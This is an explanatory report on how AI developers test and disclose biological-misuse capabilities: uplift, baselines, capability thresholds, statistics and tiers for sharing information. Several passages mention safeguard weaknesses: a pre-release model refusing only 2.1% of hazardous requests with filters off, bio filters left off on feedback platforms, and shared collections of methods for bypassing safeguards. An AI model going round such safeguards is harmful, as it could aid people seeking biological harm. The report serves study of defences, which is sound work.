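# Reporting the biological-misuse capabilities of AI models

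## Why developers report on biological misuse

Biological misuse of AI means using an AI model to help create, obtain or release something biological that harms people, animals or crops. Several companies that build large AI models test for this risk before release and publish part of what they find. Their reports can cover the biological data a model was trained on, any tuning for biological work, results on biological tests, the safeguards around the model and how users have broken the rules.

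Most of this appears in a model report, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Companies call it a system card or a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers tests of biological skill, hacking ability and resistance to manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats biology together with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Some companies split the material between documents. Anthropic issues a card with each model, such as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and periodically publishes a longer document on all its models, most recently its *Risk Report* (2026). Google DeepMind summarises its results in model cards and gives them in full in separate safety reports, such as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

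### The vocabulary

Much of the biology that could help an attacker is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or capability can also serve beneficial ends such as medicine. People grow microbes in large tanks to make beer and insulin, for example, and an attacker might want the same skill. A developer therefore cannot block the dangerous part of biology without affecting the rest. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic classifies virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use fields. It sends requests in those fields to a different model, and it concedes that because of this, Fable cannot yet be used for professional biology research or drug development.

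Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model, compared with the same person or a similar one without it. Suppose twenty students have to work out why a batch of bread dough failed to rise. Ten have a search engine, and six of them find the cause. The other ten have a search engine and a chatbot, and eight of them find it. The chatbot's uplift on this task is two students in ten. The tools and performance of the group without the chatbot are the non-AI baseline, and the value of a claim about uplift depends on that baseline. If the first group had worked with no help, the difference would probably have been larger but would have meant less, since anyone can use a search engine.

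A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials, such as yeast growing on a plate of nutrient jelly. This work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and seldom write down. An experienced baker, for example, can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe can't fully convey that feel. OpenAI hypothesises that wet-lab skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice who wants to cause biological harm. It therefore tests its models with questions meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers or know people who do the work.

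Researchers disagree about how high that barrier is. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI gives uplift mainly on digital tasks, while tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial obstacles in controlled laboratory studies. They also cite an analysis by researchers who think the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated. If those researchers are right, a high score on a written test is more worrying than the laboratory studies suggest.

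An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. For example, a botanist who publishes the exact location of a rare orchid helps thieves as well as colleagues. Similarly, a very detailed report on a model's biological abilities, including the test questions and the best answers, could help the people it was meant to guard against.

### General language models and biological AI models

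General language models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, learn mostly from text, and people use them by asking questions or setting tasks in ordinary language. Chan and colleagues say that these models retrieve and combine scientific information for biologists, write code, and help plan experiments and troubleshoot.

Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences. They predict the properties of molecules, estimate the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from the sequence of its building blocks. ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein that shares 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA.

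The main worry with a general model is that it could bring a person with little training closer to the competence of a specialist. A biological AI model is of little use to someone who cannot define the design problem or build the result, so the concern is more about what it might add to the abilities of people who already have skills and a laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, the techniques developers use to make general models behave safely also transfer poorly to biological ones.

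The long model reports of a few large companies cover only part of the field. An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. It examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so anyone can copy and alter them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) relays a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

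The boundary between general models and biology models is also becoming less clear. Claude, a general model, has designed proteins that bind to a chosen target, and Chan and colleagues note that experiments confirmed the designs. OpenAI has a model for the life sciences, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of medicinal chemistry and genomics alongside several of the misuse tests OpenAI runs on its general models.

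### What only the developer can see

Anyone can question a released model, but they will learn little about how it was developed or what it could do without its safeguards, and nothing about what other people ask it.

Training data is the clearest example of information that outsiders lack. Anthropic describes its own as "a proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. An outside scientist cannot tell whether a model's knowledge of virology comes from textbooks or from a specialised collection of laboratory records.

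Developers also have versions of a model that the public never uses. A model may refuse a task it is able to do, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. Even a finished model may exist in more than one form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use.

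Outsiders can test unreleased versions of a model only if the developer gives them access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness found through such access. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risk, received the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its public release. It ran a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) made up of hazardous requests. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so an ordinary user could not have noticed the weakness.

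Companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of such models, to narrow the gap between what developers know and what the public knows.

Test results stay private unless the developer releases them, and the tests themselves are often private too. OpenAI worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which it has not published. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but it also prevents outside scientists from repeating the test.

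User activity is the hardest thing to observe from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It had disrupted these cases between December and August. Bettelheim and Owens report that in two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses, which enhances a pathogen in order to study it. An outside body could hardly have assembled that list without the company's records. Even with the records, Anthropic found it difficult to determine intent, because sophisticated users can hide their motives.

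### Three purposes of reporting

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should share more of this knowledge. The ten authors, who came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, set out what developers should report and three goals for reporting it.

One reason is to raise awareness of risk. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, records tangible harms from systems already in use, but not anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. That is a serious gap in biology, where the outcome people most fear is rare and catastrophic, and recording it only after it happens is too late.

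Another reason to report is to improve practice across the industry. A developer that learns of a new capability or a failed safeguard elsewhere can revise its own safety rules, emergency plans or customer checks. Kolt and colleagues also expect scrutiny to change incentives, because a company that must show its test results has less reason to rush and outside experts can check its claims. There are already signs of shared practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on virology questions from SecureBio, though their test settings differ, so comparing their scores directly is unreliable.

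The third goal is to keep regulators informed. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose "foundation" models. Kolt and colleagues cite this as an example of lawmakers being caught off guard. A prompt report of a new biological capability would give a government's security specialists time to request further tests or propose new controls.

Kolt and colleagues argue largely by analogy with aviation, health care and finance, where reporting has a long history. They do not measure whether reporting has made an AI model safer. SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra modestly supports their argument, since an outside finding led to a repair before release, but the finding came from private testing and became public only afterwards.

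Reporting also has drawbacks. Developers may give away trade secrets, damage their reputations or expose themselves to lawsuits, and each has reason to hold back if its rivals do. Kolt and colleagues add that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some companies from testing rigorously. Reports may also be wrong or incomplete, and criminals may intercept them. To address the worries about secrecy, Kolt and colleagues mainly propose sorting the information and sending different parts to different readers.

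### Three groups of information

The sorting produces three groups. In an appendix on biosecurity, Kolt and colleagues give examples for each.

| Group | General content | Examples for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods, capabilities, applications | Biology-related training data; methods of optimising for biological tasks; tests of biological skill, including tacit knowledge; intended users |
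| Risks and harms | Risk assessments, incidents and near misses, dangerous capabilities | Methods and results of misuse tests; improvement over non-AI methods; records of use and of violations |
| Mitigations | Technical safeguards, organisational risk management | Decisions to leave dual-use material out of training; refusal training; identity checks; plans for handling incidents |

The entry on training data covers all biology-related data, including papers, experimental protocols and datasets from any field of the life sciences, whether or not anyone considers them dangerous. Optimisation covers both tuning a model for a particular biological capability, such as analysing genetic sequences, and connecting it to specialised biological software. The tests of skill range from forming ideas and designing experiments to laboratory procedure and tacit knowledge.

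The proposed reporting on risks and harms would include results on a list of dangerous capabilities, with particular attention to what the model adds beyond existing non-AI methods. It would also include records of who gained access to dual-use capabilities, many of whom would be legitimate scientists, and records of violations of the usage policy (the developer's rules on what users may do with a model).

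Kolt and colleagues would send the first group to governments only, and the other two to governments, participating developers and independent experts. They admit that the groups overlap. For example, a list of the biology papers in a training set belongs to the first group and the decision to exclude certain papers belongs to the third, but anyone who reads about the decision learns something about the list.

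### What developers published in autumn 2026

Developers now routinely report the results of biological tests. In September, OpenAI reported four tests of wet-lab skill and tacit knowledge for GPT-6 Astra, with expert scores for comparison. In the same month, Anthropic combined automated tests with ratings by specialists, on a scale whose lowest point is "No useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again has sections on biological tests, threats and safeguards. The range of tests is also growing. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights a new test in which the model carries out part of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms.

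Both companies write far less about training data. OpenAI has one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and the filtering of personal information. Anthropic has a paragraph but doesn't break out the biology data. In their September cards, neither company mentions tuning for biological work when describing training.

Developers publish plenty of information about safeguards, but it is uneven. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a comparison of what AI companies disclose, found that companies reveal less about risks than about capabilities, and that they outline their safeguards but seldom publish evidence of how well they work. Model reports rarely include records of violations. Anthropic's September card has no section on them, and the company published its five suspected biological cases in a separate threat assessment nine days later.

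## Choosing the capabilities to report and the non-AI comparison

A general language model can attempt almost any question in biology, so a developer has to decide which abilities matter enough to test and report. One published starting point is the biosecurity appendix by Kolt and colleagues, which lists eight dangerous capabilities that fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Abilities on the list | Harmless parallel from brewing |
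|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplying dual-use biological information; describing which agents are hazardous | Explaining why some yeasts tolerate more alcohol than others |
| Planning | Combining known ideas into new biological tools; spotting weak points in biological defences | Working out the order of steps for a new beer |
| Design | Proposing altered or enhanced versions of controlled agents | Proposing a yeast variant with a milder flavour |
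| Practical assistance | Instructing someone how to obtain or make an agent; completing production from start to finish; helping to turn biology into a weapon | Finding out why a fermentation has stalled |

Information is the easiest group of capabilities to test because a developer can set written questions and mark the answers. Practical assistance is harder to test because the value of laboratory advice depends partly on who follows it.

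For all these abilities, Kolt and colleagues especially want evidence of "marginal improvements" over existing non-AI methods. A university library also has dual-use information, so a developer that reports only its model's correct answers has not shown that the model makes anything easier.

The appendix does not specify whom the model is helping, how large an improvement has to be, or which non-AI methods to compare it with. Each developer has to make these choices, which can determine whether the model appears to add a great deal or nothing.

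### Serious outcomes first

No developer could test every ability against every organism and every possible harm. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers first test for abilities that could make it easier to start a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants. It covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks, because an outbreak does the same damage either way.

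*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a later version in the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, explains why transmissible diseases should come first. A toxin, or a microbe that does not pass from person to person, can hurt many people, but the harm is self-limited. A transmissible disease can keep spreading, overwhelm hospitals and force governments into severe containment measures. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this priority differs from traditional biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, less serious events. A developer that follows the proposal may publish little about smaller attacks, even if those are more likely, so a lack of published results would not show that the risk of such attacks is low.

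Pannu and colleagues also want developers to assess capabilities instead of working through a list of named pathogens. Biotechnology increasingly uses parts of organisms to confer new traits, so a list of whole organisms can miss the danger and give a false sense of security. Pannu and colleagues still consider lists useful for controlling who may obtain an organism. A focus on capabilities also suits public reports, because a sentence about "help with production at scale" reveals less than a table of scores for individual pathogens.

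Their own examples of worrying capabilities are partly forecasts. In the journal version, they judged that scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the examples. A developer that uses such a list therefore needs to separate the abilities its model has shown from those the developer is watching for.

There is no agreed threshold for serious harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios with at least 100 casualties. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19. An attack that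 injured 200 people would meet Gupta and colleagues' threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

### An actor, a bottleneck and evidence

A category can name a serious outcome and still be untestable. Pannu and colleagues criticise the question of whether an AI tool increases the risk of "bioweapons planning" as ambiguous, too narrow and hard to apply to anything but language models. A developer can make the category testable by specifying the person being helped, the obstacle that person faces, and the evidence that the model reduces it.

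Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, define the actor unusually precisely. For biology, participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, but not a biology degree. A result from this group is weak evidence about people with no training, and weaker evidence about professional biologists.

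The bottleneck matters because the hardest steps do the most to limit the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an amateur wants to repair an antique clock and has a 90% chance of finding the manual, then a 50% chance of obtaining a replacement part, and finally a 10% chance of fitting it correctly. The chance of completing the repair is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%. A chatbot that always finds the manual raises this only to 5%, while one that doubles the chance of fitting the part raises it to 9%. A developer that tested only the search for manuals would report a perfect score on a step that most amateurs could already complete.

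Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that getting information is usually an early stage, and that an attacker would still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They therefore recommend analysing every stage of an attack instead of testing only the information a model can provide. The estimates also help explain why developers worry about practical assistance, since a model that substantially enlarged that group would matter more than one that made facts quicker to find.

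Developers can start from bottlenecks that others have already identified. In 2018, a panel of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine described barriers to the misuse of biotechnology, such as gaps in scientific knowledge and the difficulty of large-scale production. Pannu and colleagues matched these barriers with AI developments. For example, they paired the difficulty of large-scale production with AI models that optimise industrial processes. These pairings are hypotheses about what AI might do, so a developer would still have to test whether its own model can do it.

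Good answers alone are weak evidence that a model lowers a barrier. In the Amazon study, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases, yet Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology over internet search. Participants may have found enough information through search alone, or failed to turn the model's good instruction into a better plan.

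OpenAI applies a similar screen to whole fields of risk. It closely tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy, and if tests can measure abilities closely tied to that harm. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. The comparison with non-AI methods therefore starts when OpenAI chooses what to test.

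### Choosing the baseline

**Internet search** is the natural baseline for a novice, who would probably start there. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group a traditional search engine, which isolates what a chatbot adds to a tool that almost everyone has. This baseline has become harder to apply because many search engines now display AI-written answers. If the comparison group reads those answers, the test compares one AI system with another and will probably understate the uplift. A developer should state whether it blocked AI-written answers.

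**Tools of a fixed past year** provide a constant baseline, so small gains from successive models add up and remain visible. OpenAI uses 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. However, nobody can fully recreate the conditions of 2021, because today's participants have learned things since then and the web contains newer papers. Ordinary laboratory tools have also improved, so a careless comparison could credit AI with progress that came from other sources.

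A fixed baseline also gradually stops distinguishing between new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, from the flagship to the fastest and cheapest, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. The label doesn't show how much more the flagship can do than the other two.

**Earlier AI models** are an easy comparison because a developer can put the same questions to the old and new models without recruiting anyone. This comparison shows only what the new release changes. According to a survey of company practice in March 2024 by Pannu and colleagues, Anthropic had two triggers for consulting experts. One was a gain of more than 25% in accuracy by people below expert level, compared with using Google alone. The other was a 25% improvement over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biology questions. Only the comparison with Google addressed what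 AI adds to non-AI methods.

A developer that compares each new model only with its predecessor can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose that 20% of beginners can complete a harmless task with a search engine, and that five successive models raise the rate to 26%, 32%, 38%, 44% and 50%. The developer will report a gain of six percentage points each time. If its threshold for concern is a gain of ten points, no model will reach it, even though the fifth model's rate is 30 points higher than the rate with search alone.

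**Expert help** is the most demanding baseline. In the same survey, Pannu and colleagues recorded that Amazon had compared a model with internet searches, science articles and paid experts. A novice who can consult a specialist already has excellent help, so this comparison tends to make a chatbot's contribution look small. It is a reasonable baseline for a wealthy organisation that can hire specialists, but much less so for a lone novice, who may not know any specialists and whose questions might alarm one.

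Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets the terms for Google DeepMind's safety reports, allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards. This is sensible for a single release, but if every company reasoned the same way, each could justify matching its least careful competitor.

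Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assessed both "marginal" risk, meaning the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk, meaning the level of risk the world would face if all developers had similar models and practices. Peppin and colleagues instead use "marginal risk" for the increase over existing tools, such as the internet. A claim of low marginal risk can therefore mean that a model adds little risk beyond that from a search engine or, much less reassuringly, beyond that from a rival chatbot.

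A report is most useful when it compares the new model with both a fixed non-AI baseline and the previous model. The first comparison shows how much AI has changed the difficulty of biological misuse in total, and the second shows how much of that change came with the new release.

### What the companies' thresholds compare

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. The threshold's wording usually implies a comparison, though sometimes only in a footnote.

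| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | Key wording | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly help individuals or groups" | None stated |
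| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Recruiting a world-leading specialist, with AI no better than the best of 2023 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A baseline without generative AI |

Assistance is "counterfactual" if the outcome would have been different without it. OpenAI's High threshold dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra shows that the company was still using the Preparedness Framework in September 2026.

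Google and OpenAI both compare a model with a baseline that lacks today's chatbots. Google's baseline excludes only generative AI, so it could include a database built in 2025. OpenAI limits its baseline to the tools available in 2021. Google also has a lower "tracked" level for the same actors, which covers significant but not severe harm.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. A footnote gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what the team would otherwise have. Anthropic therefore includes help that a 2023 chatbot could already give in its baseline for novel weapons, while OpenAI and Google would count that help as part of the uplift. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic requires significant help but does not specify a baseline.

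The wording of a threshold can also change between reports. In the February risk report, Anthropic described novel weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The policy in force since July refers to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, which is a lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) says in the policy's change log that it revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". Anyone comparing reports from before and after such a change needs to check that they use the same threshold.

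None of the three companies quantifies "meaningful", "significantly" or "additional". For instance, OpenAI does not specify what share of novices a model would have to enable. The companies therefore have considerable room for judgement when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Absolute and relative uplift

When a trial counts successes and failures, there are two simple ways to express the difference:

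Absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

Suppose 160 volunteers attempt a harmless task, half with only a search engine and half with a search engine and a chatbot. In the chatbot group, 32 of 80 succeed (40%), compared with 20 of 80 (25%) in the other group. The absolute uplift is 15 percentage points and the relative uplift is 1.6.

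Another 160 volunteers would give slightly different figures, so the report also needs a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The usual approximation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance:

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 80 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.073

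Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. The trial is evidence that the chatbot helps, but it is compatible with either a trivial or a very large effect.

Now suppose the task is much harder. With the chatbot, 4 of 75 people succeed, and without it, 2 of 75. The relative uplift is 2, so a headline could truthfully say that AI doubled the success rate. But the absolute uplift is only 2.7 points, with an interval from about −4 to +9 points. Because the interval includes zero, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot helped, had no effect or slightly lowered the success rate. The approximation is also crude when so few people succeed, so a method designed for small counts would be better.

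This does not show that the chatbot is harmless. If the true rates were 5.3% and 2.7%, researchers would need roughly 850 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The most dangerous tasks are likely to be ones that few novices can complete, so small trials of them will often be inconclusive.

Absolute uplift is usually the better guide to consequences, because it can be converted into a number of additional successes. If 1,000 people attempted the easier task, a gain of 15 percentage points would mean 150 more successes. Relative uplift is useful when success is rare, since a rise from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000 looks negligible in percentage points but is a fivefold increase. A report that gives the raw counts lets readers calculate both.

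The developer also has to decide how much uplift counts, preferably before seeing the results. Gupta and colleagues call an uplift "material" only if it is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of the scale's range. The uplift must meet both conditions when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues also tighten the significance test to allow for the number of measures they examine, because a researcher who looks at 20 measures will probably find a "significant" difference by luck.

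The 15-point gain in the easier task would pass the size requirement, since 10% of a scale from 0 to 100 is 10 points. It would only narrowly pass the usual 5% test of significance. If the researchers had measured one other outcome and corrected for testing two, the result would no longer be significant. A rule this strict protects a developer from false alarms but makes a real, modest uplift easier to miss.

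### The dispute over marginal risk

Some researchers think concern about AI and biology exceeds what the evidence supports. Peppin and colleagues, from universities, AI companies and a policy institute, reviewed the published research in 2025 and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. They examined four studies of whether language models help people find information and plan an attack. One had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show that the models added anything to a search engine. Two made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was statistically significant. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, was involved in three of the four studies.

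Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about the models of the time. They still wanted clearer comparison groups, more attention to models built for biology, and studies that connect access to information with the later stages of an attack. They also warned governments against requiring assessments that lack a sound method.

Their criticism of the missing baseline is hard to answer, and it supports Kolt and colleagues' demand for a comparison with non-AI methods. Their conclusion about risk is less well supported. One of the null results came from a study that compared only 15 teams, according to Gupta and colleagues, and a trial that small could easily miss a useful effect. The four studies also tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Pannu and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that such early studies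 were neither definitive nor a guide to future models.

Developers reply that certainty may come too late. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* reports that OpenAI has said it is not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. OpenAI acted on that view when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

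The argument for precaution is that a company can later relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo a pandemic. However, a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some medical researchers, and Pannu and colleagues warn that overly broad controls would lead to a loss of scientific knowledge and weaker preparation for natural outbreaks. How much evidence a developer should wait for therefore depends on how likely the harm is, how much the safeguards would reduce it and how much they would hinder legitimate users. The two sides disagree most about the likelihood of harm, which existing tests measure least well. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers that is largely about the gap between test scores and real-world risk.

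The two positions are easier to reconcile in a report than in a release decision. A developer can report that it found uplift over a named baseline, that it ran a trial large enough to detect a meaningful effect and found none, or that its evidence was too weak to tell. It can add safeguards in any of these cases. OpenAI separated the precaution from the evidence in its statement about GPT-5, so a sceptic could accept the finding and still dispute the decision.

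## Deciding who receives each piece of information

Readers can judge a claim about uplift only if they know how the developer reached it. Some of that detail could help an attacker, and some would help a competitor. A developer can publish each piece of information, share it with a restricted group who have a reason to see it, or keep it among the few people responsible for dealing with the problem. Restricted sharing lets a developer show government scientists a detailed test method without publishing it where criminals could read it.

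### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its March 2025 paper, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, proposes a reporting tier for each part of a biological test. The paper recommends sharing information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create an information hazard or an "attention hazard", in which publicity itself draws people towards a form of misuse.

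The public tier includes the research question, the general field of biology and an outline of the methods. For instance, a developer can state that it used a benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and print one question without its hazardous details. This lets outside experts judge whether the method suits the research question. The profile of any human participants is also public, because a result from doctoral students is weak evidence about novices. The Forum would publish headline findings, such as accuracy and the overall risk level before and after safeguards, because they make safety claims more credible. It would also publish the study's limitations to prevent misreading. If the benchmark is already public, the developer should report its methods and results in full.

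The restricted tier is for "trusted networks", such as government agencies, established researchers, other developers and key suppliers. It includes the full threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and how the AI model might help. Specialists need this to check that a test measures the right thing, but an attacker could use it as a plan. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep the full version mostly private even from trusted contacts. Detailed methods also belong in the restricted tier because they may include hazardous datasets or a company's own benchmarks. Detailed interpretation of the results belongs there too, because an attacker could learn from it where the model helps most.

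Elicitation was harder to assign to a tier because the experts the Forum consulted disagreed about it. Many wanted developers to publish how they brought out a model's best performance, since a low score means little if the testers barely tried. Others feared that this would teach people to get more out of the model. The Forum put the details in the restricted tier and suggested that developers could publish the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of software tools.

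The private tier contains specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. Until a developer fixes a vulnerability, anyone who learns of it can exploit it, so only those who need to act should know. The Forum would allow wider sharing after a repair or a set period, such as 12 months. A gap in Anthropic's safeguards became public only after it closed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Announcing the gap while it was open would have told all of them that the filters were off, but the delay kept the public from questioning the company about it at the time.

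Private datasets, such as unpublished test questions, may contain hazardous material, and publishing them lets later models learn the answers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators describe how they created and checked such a dataset, possibly with invented examples, instead of releasing it. SecureBio withholds the answers and scoring information for its private tests even from the developers whose models it assesses. It gives them summary statistics, so they cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

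The Canadian guidance also distinguishes three audiences (the public, trusted actors and developers), but its default is to "maximize transparency". This default matters most for borderline items such as the exact instructions given to graders, which would probably be public under the Canadian approach and restricted under the Forum's.

### When the result changes the tier

The Forum lists 18 kinds of information and marks eight as dependent on the test result. One of these is the name of the tested model. The name is normally harmless, and other researchers need it to interpret or repeat the test. But if the test shows that the model readily gives dangerous answers and has weak safeguards, an attacker who learns the name will know which model to use. The guidance is not entirely consistent here. It recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help,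 but also says developers should not publish the name if the model has a vulnerability that could greatly increase the risk.

Some experts want developers to be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability (an "inability" claim). One reason is that the details should be less hazardous, since the developer looked for the capability and did not find it. The other is that outsiders need to be able to check the claim. A model may do badly because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor prompts or left its safeguards on. If the developer wrongly attributes poor results to a lack of skill, it may release the model with too little protection.

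When a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This protects dangerous details, but the most capable models then receive the least public scrutiny. The exception could become the usual case for a company like OpenAI, which rates its whole GPT-5.6 family as High. Withholding details can also reveal the result, because if a developer publishes full methods after every reassuring test, readers will guess what happened when it stops. Deciding before the test what to publish after either result would not solve this problem, but it would make it harder for a developer to hide an embarrassing result by claiming that publication would be dangerous.

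### Who counts as trusted

The Forum bases its tiers mainly on how widely information can safely be shared. Kolt and colleagues focus on who could act on it. They would let only governments see everything and would withhold development information from participating developers and independent experts.

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving information should be able to keep it secure, understand it and act on it, and should be independent enough to do so impartially. They admit that governments will need significant time and talent to reach that standard. They suggest that biosecurity agencies might receive the biological information, so that no single office has to understand everything. Outside experts, they say, need strong information security, knowledge of a relevant field and the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be exploited.

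Access is reciprocal, so only developers that contribute information receive any. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without sharing. However, the companies that stay out may be the ones that most need a warning. If a way around one model's safeguards also works on a rival's model, excluding the rival leaves its model exposed. Small academic groups that build biological AI models may also have little to contribute. An exception for urgent warnings would reduce the danger while reserving other information for members.

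The industry has built a narrower version of this arrangement. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or safeguards, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The rules also protect intellectual property and are meant to keep the exchange within competition law.

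Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the agreement works. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. A later update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use biological requests. The update gives no figures and describes no specific fix. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and is exploring links with governments, but so far only its six members have exchanged information, without the independent experts whom Kolt and colleagues would include.

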